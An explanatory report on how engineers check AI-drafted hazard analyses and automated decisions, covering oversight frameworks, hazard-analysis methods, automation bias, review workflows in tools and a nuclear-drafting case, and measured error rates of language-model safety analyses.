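# How safety engineers check AI-generated analyses and automated decisions: practice, tools and limits

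## What does it mean to check an automated decision?

Organisations use machine-learning systems to score loan applicants, flag abnormal medical scans, sort alarms in control rooms and draft the documents in which engineers argue that a machine is safe. These systems make mistakes, so a person, called the reviewer, usually has the job of checking their output. The output can be a score, a classification, a drafted analysis or a completed task.

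*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that reduces the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. By this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A reviewer who signs every form and changes nothing may satisfy a procedure, but the signature alone does not reduce risk.

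### Decisions and analyses

People often confuse two kinds of checking. In the first, the reviewer judges a decision by asking whether, for example, an alarm is real, a credit score is right, or a scan shows a bleed. In the second, the reviewer judges an analysis, such as a list of the ways a machine could hurt someone, and has to determine whether the items are correct and whether the list is complete.

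Automated decisions are easier to check than analyses because someone has already defined what counts as correct. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a paper about policing, explains that when a system produces only a score or a category, its developers have tested it on a well-defined task and know its accuracy. The human reviewer adds context that the system lacks and decides whether the result makes sense, without needing to retrace the calculation.

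Engineers can also count right and wrong decisions. Suppose a system classifies 200 alarms and gets 10 wrong, an error prevalence of 5%. The reviewer corrects 6 of the 10, a catch rate of 60%, but also makes 4 false overrides, changing classifications that were right. That leaves 8 wrong classifications instead of 10, so the review reduces errors by only 20%, despite the 60% catch rate.

Some systems attach a confidence to each output, and calibration is how closely that confidence matches actual accuracy. In a well-calibrated system, outputs given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A seeded error is a known mistake that someone places among real outputs to test or reward the reviewer.

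Analyses do not fit this scheme well. Relins and Birks point out that in a long piece of reasoning, correct facts can support a faulty argument, relevant evidence can be missing, and the whole can mislead even though no single sentence is false. They also argue that to find an error in an analysis, the reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out independently. Reviewers who can do that did not need the system, while those who can't are unable to verify its output.

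The dilemma is overstated for listed failures. An engineer can compare one with the plant drawings in a few minutes, and may well confirm a failure they would never have thought of unprompted. The dilemma is much harder to escape for unlisted failures.

### Four methods on one water tank

A hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm. Four methods come up repeatedly in work on AI-drafted analyses, and a tank of water heated by a gas burner is enough to show how they differ. A temperature device signals a controller, which shuts the gas valve when the water is hot enough. A relief valve opens if the pressure gets too high.

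A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) lists possible deviations from a system's intended behaviour by applying guide words such as "no", "more" or "other than" to each part of that behaviour. For example, applying "more" to water temperature gives overheated water, and the team then asks what could cause the overheating and what would follow.

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst works upward from the components, listing each part, the ways it can fail, and the cause and effect of each failure. One row for the tank might read "relief valve; stuck closed; dirt or corrosion; excess pressure cannot escape".

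A fault tree works the other way, starting from one unwanted event and using AND and OR to show which combinations of failures would cause it. For example, the tank ruptures if the relief valve fails to lift AND any of these happen: the temperature device fails to trigger the controller, the controller fails to actuate the gas valve, OR the gas valve fails to close.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. The analyst names the losses to prevent, draws the control loops, identifies unsafe control actions and works out why they might occur. "The controller leaves the gas on when the water is already too hot" is an unsafe control action. It can happen even when every part works as specified, for instance because the designers put the temperature sensor where the water stays cool.

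The choice of method affects what an analyst is likely to find. FMEA considers failures one at a time, so it can miss a rupture that requires two simultaneous failures. A badly placed temperature device fits awkwardly into both FMEA and a fault tree because it is not a component failure. Leveson and Thomas (2018), the leading advocates of STPA, write in *STPA Handbook* that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more.

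### Why a missing hazard is hard to see

The tank's fault tree comes from the original Bell Laboratories study of the method, and Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, reprints it. Call the relief-valve failure A and the other three B, C and D. If the failures are independent, the probability of a rupture is

P(rupture) = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C)) × (1 − P(D))]

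With invented figures of 1 in 1,000 for the relief valve and 1 in 100 for each of the others, the answer is about 3 in 100,000. A reviewer can check whether the failure rates match the manufacturer's data, whether the AND is correct, and whether the same corrosion could jam both valves, which would violate the assumption of independence.

If we delete D, the gas valve that fails to close, the tree is still tidy and every remaining line is still true, but the computed probability falls to about 2 in 100,000. The omission makes the tank look safer, and the reviewer has no faulty entry to find.

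Real fault trees have gaps of this kind. Thomas reproduces one for an aircraft collision avoidance system with no branch for the air traffic controller failing to notice an alert on the screen. Another, for proposed airspace procedures, covers air traffic control checking a speed difference incorrectly but omits the possibility that nobody checks it. Thomas argues that analysts build these trees from their own mental picture of the system, so there is no way to verify that they have identified all the causes.

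In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) likewise concludes that nobody can confirm before deployment that an AI-assisted safety analysis contains every failure that could lead to harm. There is also no answer key to compare the analysis with, since five experienced engineers will draw five different fault trees of the same system. Siddique adds that verifying the listed items tends to take reviewers' time away from searching for missing ones, because verification is a bounded task with visible progress, while the search is open-ended and may turn up nothing.

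One partial remedy is to do a second analysis using a different method. In *Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML* (2016), a safety analyst applied HAZOP guide words to diagrams of how people would use a robot called MIRAS. The analyst found every hazard that an earlier workshop with robotics experts had found, plus new ones, such as the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency. Comparing two lists of hazards can expose a gap in one of them, but two lists that agree may both omit the same hazard.

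Guide words also let a reviewer check whether an analysis is complete relative to the model, by seeing whether the team applied every word to every part of it. But if the model doesn't include a maintenance worker, no empty cell will show that the team missed the possibility that someone might shut off the relief valve and forget to reopen it.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) treats "the hazard analysis identifies all relevant scenarios" as a separate claim in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. It proposes supporting that claim with continuous review by suitable people at the right times, which is much weaker than proof. The instructions for an AI STPA tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) similarly separate completeness from correctness. After each major section, the tool must ask the engineer which items to add, which to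 remove or modify, and which need more detail. The engineer therefore considers completeness when deciding what to add and correctness when deciding what to remove, and still has to supply the answers.

The two errors also have different consequences. Listing a spurious hazard wastes some engineering time, whereas a missed hazard may go undiscovered until an accident. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026), which discusses laboratory safety, calls the missed hazard by far the more consequential failure in high-risk settings.

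### In, on and over the loop

Engineers describe a human reviewer as being in, on or over the loop. A person in the loop approves each output before it takes effect. At the water tank, this means an operator must approve each relighting of the burner. A person on the loop watches the system act and intervenes if something looks wrong. At the tank, this operator watches the controller relight the burner and can cut the gas. A person over the loop sets the rules beforehand and reviews overall results afterwards, like an engineer who sets the tank's maximum temperature and reads the monthly log.

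In-the-loop and on-the-loop control differ in what happens if the person does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a person in the loop to a gate, without which no output can take effect, and a person on the loop to a switch, which can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. A reviewer whose sign-off is compulsory is in the loop, even if signing off has become routine, while a reviewer who has thirty seconds to veto an action is on the loop. Usage varies for periodic audits and limits set in advance, which Baum and Laux treat as forms of on-the-loop control but other writers would call "over the loop".

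Speed often determines which position is practical. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends in-the-loop control for separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes how AI agents, which carry out many steps towards a goal by themselves, instead produce streams of small actions with no clear decision points. Reviewing every action would defeat the purpose of using an agent, but the reviewer can examine the trace, the record of steps, tool calls and stated reasons that an agent leaves behind.

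Each position has a typical way of failing. According to Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, people in the loop start to rubber-stamp decisions when the volume is high, people on the loop lose attention, and people over the loop notice harm to individuals late. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that having a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected to move to having one on the loop as their confidence in the systems grows.

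An engineer who must sign off an AI-drafted hazard analysis is in the loop, the position with the most formal control. The engineer can refuse to sign, but that doesn't help with the missing gas valve unless the engineer notices it is missing.

### A framework for oversight

Checking an automated decision rarely involves only a single reviewer. The framework of Gaube and colleagues, which grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others, starts from a task layer, which consists of the task, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation around them. In their example, an AI tool looks for acute bleeding in head scans, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. A radiologist makes the diagnosis under the hospital's protocols.

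An oversight layer surrounds the task layer and can be divided into at least three types. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report for one patient. Systemic oversight uses evidence from many cases to change the system or the way people work with it. For example, a designer might notice accuracy drifting over several months and retrain the model. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. One person can hold several roles, so the radiologist who uses the tool may also be its real-time overseer.

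The same division suits safety engineering. A reviewer who restores the missing gas-valve branch is doing real-time oversight. It is systemic oversight when someone reads the drafts for twenty tanks, sees that none mentions maintenance errors, and rewrites the tool's instructions. That pattern would be hard to spot from one draft.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three aims, in increasing order of difficulty. Handover means that a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection means finding inadequate outputs and deciding whether to override them. Synergy means relying on the system when it is right and intervening when it is wrong, well enough that the pair does better than either would alone. In the alarm example, the 6 corrected alarms are successes of error detection. Assessing synergy would also require counting the 4 false overrides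 and knowing how many mistakes the reviewer would have made alone, which the example does not give. If the reviewer would have made only 7, they did worse with the system's help.

The framework organises the problem, but there is little evidence so far that it improves review. Gaube and colleagues tried their documentation template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. Finding this on paper is useful, but the researchers tested whether the template was workable and did not measure whether reviewers caught more errors.

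### Two kinds of error, and Bainbridge's irony

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong output despite available evidence against it. For example, software labels a high temperature reading as a sensor fault, and the operator ignores the reading even though the pressure gauge is also climbing. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the software raises no alarm and the operator never looks at the gauge. Darapaneni and colleagues summarise a 1999 flight-task experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues that found both errors. Participants followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and they cross-checked less when the automation was present.

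A reviewer of a hazard analysis makes a commission error by accepting a wrong branch of the fault tree, and an omission error by failing to add a missing one. Avoiding omission errors takes good knowledge of the system and practice in analysing it. Automation tends to erode both, according to an argument made more than forty years ago.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote that designers of process plants and flight decks automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rare and difficult ones. The operator no longer gets routine practice, so both physical skills and the ability to recall how the process behaves deteriorate. By the time the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong that requires more skill than usual to handle.

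Bainbridge argues that watching the automation is no easier. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. And if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for judging whether those decisions are right.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents and adds that people who learn a task with an agent's help may never acquire the skill. Not all of Bainbridge's reasoning applies to safety analysis. The half-hour limit has little bearing on it, because an engineer reviewing a document is not monitoring a display on which little happens. The point about practice applies more directly, because an engineer who only corrects AI-drafted fault trees seldom has to build one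 from scratch, which is the exercise most likely to reveal a missing branch.

Bainbridge's main remedy was to keep people practising, with a short period of manual control in each shift or, failing that, time on a simulator. Because the most successful automated systems rarely need a human to intervene, they may need the largest investment in training. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge concluded that training for such faults has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

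## What does the checking work consist of from day to day?

Most of the checking happens one case at a time. For example, a water tank's alarm software might label a temperature reading of 150°C as "sensor fault, no action needed", and an operator would have to approve the label before the alarm clears.

### Checking a single output

The operator first confirms what the software decided, which sensor reading and other signals it used, when the reading was taken, and which software version was running. This is clerical work, but an operator who skips it may check a reading from the wrong tank.

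Next the operator checks whether the sensor is connected and recently calibrated, and whether 150°C lies within the range for which the developers tested the software. If they tested it only on tanks below 110°C, its accuracy figures do not apply to this alarm. Similarly, Gaube and colleagues note that a tool for detecting brain bleeds on head scans may do worse when the patient moved during the scan or has recently had surgery.

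The operator then tests the label against evidence from a source other than the suspect sensor, since reading that sensor again would prove nothing. In a closed tank that holds only water and steam, the absolute pressure is about 4.8 bar at 150°C, compared with about 1 bar at 100°C. If the pressure gauge shows 4.7 bar, the water is about 150°C and the label is wrong. People who use an automated insulin pump can make a similar check with a finger-prick blood test when the pump's advice does not fit how they feel.

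Looking for what is missing takes a separate effort, because nothing on the screen prompts the operator to do it. If the water is at 150°C, the controller should have closed the gas valve long ago. The operator looks for a record of the valve closing and finds none, so there is a second fault that the software didn't flag.

The operator can then accept the label, amend it, override it or escalate the case to someone else. In an air traffic control example from Gaube and colleagues, a controller can also ask a pilot, a supervisor or ground staff to verify a recommendation. If the risk is severe, the controller can temporarily disable some of the AI functions and return to manual procedures. A reviewer who has only "approve" and "reject" buttons will probably approve an output that is mostly right.

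The last step is to record the reason. A later reader can judge whether an override was correct from the entry "Overrode: pressure gauge agrees with temperature", but not from "overrode" alone. Air traffic control systems already log every action and voice exchange, but these logs include reasons only when someone states them.

### Checking a drafted hazard analysis

An engineer who reviews an AI-drafted hazard analysis takes the same steps over a much longer period. The order matters more, because a mistake in the system description affects every hazard identified from that description.

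Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, designed its hazard-analysis assistant, AS-PHALT, with this in mind. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* explains that the engineer first types a short account of the system, which the tool turns into a list of requirements. For the water tank, one might be "close the gas valve when the water reaches 80°C". The engineer has to review and correct this description before the tool proposes any hazards. During this review, the engineer should add the maintenance worker who sometimes shuts off the relief valve, because the tool is unlikely to suggest hazards involving someone the description leaves out.

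In the second phase, the tool proposes hazards under categories that follow safety standards. The engineer removes duplicates, flags irrelevant entries and refines the list. The structured format makes this quicker than reading long paragraphs, but the engineer still has to set aside time for additions.

In the third phase, the tool provisionally rates each hazard's severity, exposure, probability and avoidability, and calculates a Safety Integrity Level (SIL) from the ratings. SILs come from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, and run from 1 to 4. For a protective function that rarely has to act, such as an emergency gas shut-off, SIL 1 permits failure in up to one demand in 10 and SIL 2 in up to one in 100. Setting the shut-off one level too low therefore permits ten times as many failures. The tool might rate a rupture as avoidable because the operator could leave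 the room. An engineer who knows that the tank stands beside a busy corridor and would burst without warning should change that rating.

Fraunhofer IKS also has a Hazard Identification Tool, which gives the language model passages from a store of safety knowledge. The tool finds these passages by having the model write a hypothetical answer and then searching for real passages that resemble it. The engineer therefore also has to check whether the passages apply to the system being analyzed.

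AS-PHALT is a proof of concept. Beck, Kreutz and Drabek report initial efficiency gains from an assistant of this kind but still consider expert oversight essential. The institute's argument for reviewing the description first is sensible, but it rests on design reasoning, not on a trial that compared engineers with and without the checkpoint.

A sister institute built LASAR, a similar tool for cars. According to Fraunhofer IESE's *LLM-Human Co-Engineering to increase efficiency of Safety Engineering Processes (HARA)*, the model first sorts a catalogue of driving situations into relevant and irrelevant ones, and the engineer checks the sorting. The discarded situations deserve particular attention because nobody will rate the danger of losing the brakes on a "steep icy road" if the model wrongly drops that situation. For the remaining situations, the model proposes ratings for severity, exposure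 and controllability (how well the people involved could avoid the harm), with reasons and examples. The engineer approves or changes each rating.

In *Towards LLM-augmented Situation Space Analysis for the Hazard and Risk Assessment*, Hillen, Helten and Reich (2024) explain that they wanted engineers involved in every decision because the model's results were not reliable enough for safety documents. Engineers who used LASAR reported more confidence in the quality of their analysis. This is weak evidence that the quality improved, because a well-argued rating can raise confidence even when it is wrong.

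Some organisations add further reviews once the draft is complete. In *Welcome Your New AI Teammate* (2024), safety experts put an AI-drafted automotive analysis through a verification review, which checks whether the content is right, and a confirmation review, which checks whether the document meets the safety standard. Their findings led to changes in the draft. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which an expert must review, classify and accept every generated scenario before it enters any document used for certification.

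### Drafting a nuclear safety document in Idaho

Idaho National Laboratory tried using AI to draft one chapter of a preliminary documented safety analysis (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*). Regulators require this document, which sets out a nuclear facility's design, hazards and safeguards for the US Department of Energy. The analysis was for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor inside DOME, a real test site for reactors of up to 20 megawatts of heat.

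The team copied the chapter's outline from an industry template and wrote a prompt for each section. Safety analysts and design engineers helped pick the source documents, which included system descriptions, engineering calculations, a hazard evaluation and an FMEA. The drafting tool was a pre-release Microsoft product running GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It split the documents into passages, retrieved those that matched each prompt and gave them to AI agents that researched, wrote and reviewed the text. The team also connected the tool to the project's central engineering database so it could look up design requirements directly.

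In the evaluation, the team first gave the prompt for one section to two newer chatbots and compared the results. It then varied the retrieval settings one at a time. Finally, nuclear safety analysts read the chapter and commented on it.

Some of the checking was simply comparing the draft with a source. The draft gave a leak-rate limit of 10,500 cubic centimetres per second, while the design document gives 5,500. The retrieval settings were also worth checking, because when the team lowered the relevance threshold to 20%, the tool added features that are common in nuclear plants but had no clear basis in the project's documents.

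The analysts had to supply most of the expertise at the end. The people who ran the tool were not nuclear safety specialists, and the software's document-wide consistency check was not working. Sinha Roy and colleagues first write that the prompts drew on what experts expected to see, but later blame some of the chapter's faults on prompts written without expert input.

The analysts estimated that starting from the draft would save about 50% of the time needed to write the document by hand. Nobody had a manually written chapter in the same template to compare with the draft, and the researchers describe their evaluation as qualitative. The chapter mainly described the plant and summarised the safety case, so the saving may well be smaller for chapters that analyse accidents, where a reviewer has to reconstruct more of the reasoning.

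### Weekly and monthly work

Systemic oversight happens less often. In Gaube and colleagues' examples from radiology and air traffic control, someone reviews the records every week or month, and also after an incident. Clinicians review insulin pump data every quarter.

Override logs are a natural place to start. Suppose reviewers usually override 5% of 400 outputs a month, or 20. If the cases are independent, the standard deviation is

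√(400 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 4.4

A month with 24 overrides is unremarkable, but 35 is more than three standard deviations above the average and needs an explanation. The recorded reasons may show that most of them involve one recently replaced sensor. A drop to 5 overrides would be just as unusual and harder to interpret, because the system may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped looking carefully. The log also omits errors that nobody noticed.

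The reviewer also watches for drift, a change in the system's accuracy over time. Warning signs include shifts in the number of alerts, longer processing times and clusters of near misses. Comparing outputs with what happened is a better test, but feedback on a hazard analysis may take years. By contrast, a developer of airline crew-planning software, interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, gets feedback within seconds when the software handles a disruption and within weeks when it draws up a monthly plan.

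After an incident, somebody has to find out why the system failed and why the reviewer did not stop it. In air traffic control, safety engineers trace the causes of problems that controllers report and turn them into technical specifications for the developers. Replay tools let investigators see the incident as it unfolded.

A software update can make earlier checks obsolete. Air traffic organisations often run a changed system in simulation for several weeks without an incident before putting it into use. One consultant interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* described engineers giving a $5 million underwater vehicle more autonomy without first repeating its controlled tests. The vehicle went off course after the third obstacle in a test area and triggered its own kill switch.

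Sometimes the supplier decides when a model is updated. The Idaho laboratory was due to lose access to GPT-4o on the government cloud on 31 March 2026, about a month after it published its study. The researchers expected the replacement, GPT-5.1, to write better drafts, but the analysts' comments describe the old model's mistakes, and the new one may make different ones.

### A radiologist and a clinical safety officer

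Hospitals have reason to assign case-by-case checks and periodic checks to different people. In Gaube and colleagues' head-scan example, a radiologist checks the haemorrhage detector's individual outputs and a clinical safety officer monitors the overall pattern.

The detector flags a head scan as a suspected bleed, moves it up the radiologist's worklist and highlights a region. The radiologist compares that region with earlier scans and the patient's history. If it turns out to be a calcium deposit, which can confuse the detector, the radiologist overrides the flag, corrects the report and notes the discrepancy. If in doubt, the radiologist can ask a colleague for a second opinion. Scans without a flag need just as careful a reading, because when the detector misses a bleed, the lack of a flag is falsely reassuring and the scan may also sit lower in the queue.

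The safety officer works from dashboards that summarise many patients. If false alarms double after the hospital installs a new scanner, the officer can see the increase, whereas each radiologist may have seen only two or three of the false alarms. The officer then considers the consequences for patients, such as unnecessary treatment. A senior radiologist audits individual decisions, which adds clinical judgment to the dashboard data.

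Their powers differ too. The radiologist can override the detector for one patient. The radiology governance committee decides whether to restrict it to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and report the problem to the vendor.

The arrangement depends on what radiologists write down. In the example, they may accept, reject or ignore the detector's output, and they document only clinically significant discrepancies. A radiologist who dismisses 30 harmless false alarms may leave no explanation for any of them. The officer can see from an audit log that the final reports differed from the detector's output, but would have to ask why.

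### What practitioners report

Researchers have collected less evidence on how safety engineers do this work in practice. The largest British source is *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. Its 247 examples of AI use came from the regulator's staff and from an industry survey run from August to November 2024. About a quarter involved generating health and safety documents, such as risk assessments.

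Respondents described mandatory human approval of safety-critical outputs, training requirements and non-AI backup systems. They also reported a shortage of competent staff and a long learning curve. At one company, managers analyse every AI-generated document and do not use AI for high-risk operations. The study relied on self-reports from people recruited mainly through LinkedIn, so it shows which controls companies claim to have, not how well they apply them.

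American safety managers report much wider use. *The Safety Shift* (2026), by Wolters Kluwer and the National Safety Council, surveyed 1,053 managers and other leaders in environment, health and safety in February and March 2026. Only 2% reported no use of AI, and 51% worried that people would rely on it too much at the expense of their own judgment. To cover for retiring staff, 44% planned to depend partly on automation or AI. Respondents also ranked AI and data skills above field experience for junior staff. This combination is worrying for review because field experience helps an engineer notice what an analysis leaves out.

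By contrast, only one in ten respondents to a 2026 survey by Astutis, a British training provider, actively used AI, according to FMJ's *Safety professionals warn of AI over-reliance risk as adoption accelerates*. The questions may explain part of the gap, since the American survey asked leaders about their organisations while Astutis asked people about themselves. Wolters Kluwer also sells safety software, as does VelocityEHS, whose survey of 1,008 professionals found that 70% trust AI-generated insights in safety decisions, according to The Safety Mag's *AI wins safety leaders' trust as returns lag behind adoption*. Many people in these surveys manage workplace safety programmes and may never review a fault tree.

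In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2025), a study of forestry machinery, 83% of the participants said they would use the AI tool in their work, but three pointed out that checking its answers would take extra manual effort. Researchers at Fraunhofer IKS, the institute behind AS-PHALT, also warn in *Interview with Mario Trapp and Florian Geissler* that generative AI can add a lot of work to safety verification.

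None of the 18 practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* had the job title "safety engineer". The closest was probably a software architect for driver-assistance systems, who said the field still lacks the tools and methods to build assurance cases for AI. O'Neil, Lock and colleagues (2025) studied engineers in the UK and the US for *Preliminary Findings of Practitioner's Perspectives on AI Adoption in Engineering Processes*. They hope their findings will encourage safety specialists to learn how to assess proposed uses of AI.

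There seem to be no published figures from 2025 or 2026 on how long safety engineers spend checking each AI output, how many hours of training they get for it, or how often they use any authority to stop a system. British companies describe mandatory approval, which may fall short of that authority because an engineer who can refuse to sign may still be unable to halt a project that is already using the draft. Time per case would be the easiest of the three figures to collect, because a tool that records when an engineer approves a hazard could also record when the engineer opened it.

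## What errors do AI-generated safety analyses contain?

Since early 2023, researchers have asked experts to grade hazard analyses written by large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The experts usually find both valid hazards and serious mistakes in the same analysis. Reported error rates vary widely, partly because each study used a different system, model and grading method.

### Early tests of ChatGPT

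In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) tested ChatGPT on a water heater much like the tank described earlier. They described three increasingly complex versions of the heater and asked 78 STPA-style questions. A typical question was whether switching on the heater too early could make the outgoing water hotter than 90°C. Both researchers, who were experienced in STPA, classified every word of the answers as useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect.

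In a test of ChatGPT on water heaters of varying complexity, 64% of the answers contained something useful and 59% contained something incorrect, so at least 23% contained both. The 64% is generous because an answer counted if any part of it was useful, and only 35% of the words were. The share of incorrect words rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 36% for the most complex one, which was still far simpler than most industrial plants. In one answer, ChatGPT wrote that the inflow valve does not affect the temperature of the outgoing water, although incoming cold water cools the tank.

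This test could not show which hazards ChatGPT would have missed, because the researchers supplied the questions. They also told ChatGPT there were no other dangerous events, after it had brought up others, such as freezing, in preliminary trials.

In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams had ChatGPT 3.5 write FMEA tables and safety advice for six consumer products, including window blinds and fire extinguishers, then surveyed product safety professionals. The professionals found the advice too generic and occasionally outlandish. ChatGPT did better at brainstorming failures and remedies than at the other tasks.

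An expert had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA, according to Siddique's summary of a study by Charalampidou and colleagues. The study's method may have caused some of those errors. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, point out that each prompt contained only one control action, so the model never received a description of the whole system. They gave GPT-4o a picture of the full control structure and report high accuracy.

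Thomas (2024), in *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, had heard of teams using ChatGPT on safety-critical systems but could not find careful studies of the approach. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, still found weaknesses in stand-alone analyses by both ChatGPT and Gemini, although ChatGPT's were generally more comprehensive.

### Gradings from 2025 and 2026

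Some of the worst results come from a HAZOP study. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and Gemini the same piping diagram and prompt, then compared the resulting worksheets with an expert's. All four models scored above 86% for similarity, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid.

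A worksheet can resemble a good one and still be mostly wrong. The line "more pressure; outlet valve stuck open; vessel ruptures" shares nearly all its words with a correct line, but it is wrong because an open outlet lets pressure escape. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. At the reported rates, 7 to 13 of those would be valid, and an engineer would have to reject or repair more than 20.

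Two papers for the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium 2026 reached more favourable, qualitative conclusions. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) used worked examples and multi-step prompts to draft a HAZOP of a portable water production system, which system experts reviewed for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. The researchers think language models may have a role in the early stages of hazard identification, but still advise caution. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, Seldon (2025) compared generated hazard analyses, safety goals and requirements with experienced engineers' work. Seldon considers the models promising for documentation, traceability and passing on knowledge, but not as replacements for experts.

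The most favourable results come from machinery. In *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, Iyenghar (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to analyse a motorised gate, an autonomous transport vehicle, a weaving machine and a printing press under ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery risk assessment. Experts compared the output with published answers, especially the required performance level, which sets how reliable a protective function must be on a scale from a to e. Accuracy averaged 85% initially and reached 100% after the experts corrected the output.

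These figures are weak evidence of how the model would perform on a new machine. The prompt for the gate included an instruction to focus on crushing and shearing injuries, and Iyenghar then credited ChatGPT with finding 100% of the hazards because it listed those two. The final score was also bound to be 100%, because the experts kept correcting the output until it matched the published answers, which an engineer analysing a new machine would not have.

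Sinha Roy and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory scored three AI drafts of one section of their reactor document from 1 to 5 on factual correctness, technical detail, completeness and citations. The draft from GPT-4o, which ran inside the drafting tool, averaged 2.5. The draft from the GPT-5.2 chatbot averaged 3.3, and the one from the Claude Sonnet 4.6 chatbot averaged 5.

Even the draft with perfect scores needs checking. A passage the researchers quote as a good example describes a reactor shutdown system with "2-out-of-4" voting, meaning it acts when two of four sensor channels agree. It then describes only three channels. The passage may omit the fourth channel, or the design documents may be inconsistent, and a reviewer should find out which.

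The largest test, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), collected 3,000 cases from industrial projects, all concerning a car that produces drive force when it should not. The researchers gave 1,000 of the cases to nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model described what could happen, rated the risk and proposed a safety goal. The researchers compared the ratings with those of certified engineers. Another language model graded the written descriptions, and its grades closely tracked the engineers' grades on a sample of 180 outputs.

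The models were almost perfect at naming the people at risk but much worse at classifying the risk, where the best accuracy was 53%. Accuracy can overstate the performance of a model that keeps choosing the most common class, so Wu and colleagues also used macro-F1, which gives every risk class equal weight. The best macro-F1 score was 0.261 out of 1. A few hand-written rules, based on facts such as the distance to the other vehicle, scored higher on this measure than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

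Wu and colleagues conclude that the models write plausible hazard descriptions but classify risk poorly. But the descriptions also seem weak, because no model in their study scored above 0.2 out of 1 for reproducing the chain of events in the engineers' version.

None of these error rates was measured on the models of late 2026. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o are several generations old, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released successors to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Current models probably invent fewer numbers. In Idaho, both newer chatbots correctly gave the leak-rate limit that GPT-4o got wrong, although they also ran in different software. There is less reason to assume that current models rate risks reliably, because GPT-5.5 and its contemporaries did so badly at it.

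### What the mistakes look like

The mistakes fall into five groups: invented facts, generic content, wrong risk ratings, broken links and omissions. These groups need different checks and will probably still apply after the error rates change.

Invented facts are often true of some other system. The nuclear safety analysts in Idaho found that the draft included boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which are not part of the gas-cooled reactor's safety design. The draft also listed the reactor's power as 600 megawatts, although the test site can host at most 20. One analyst suspected that the model was generalising from larger reactors of the same type. An invented safety system is especially dangerous because it makes the plant look better protected than it is. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* also warns of citations to safety standards that do not apply or do not exist. A reviewer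 can catch most of these errors by comparing the draft with the design documents and the standards.

Generic content is harder to object to because it is usually true. In Diemert and Weber's study, ChatGPT's responses often included the advice that the heater's controller should monitor the water temperature and that safety mechanisms should be in place. This is correct, but it does not answer whether a particular action could cause overheating. Similarly, "operator error could cause overheating" applies to any heater. A more useful answer would describe something an engineer can prevent, such as "a maintenance worker shuts the relief valve and forgets to reopen it". Sometimes the output is generic because the input is. Collier and colleagues gave ChatGPT only the type of product, such as "window blinds", so it had no particular design to analyse.

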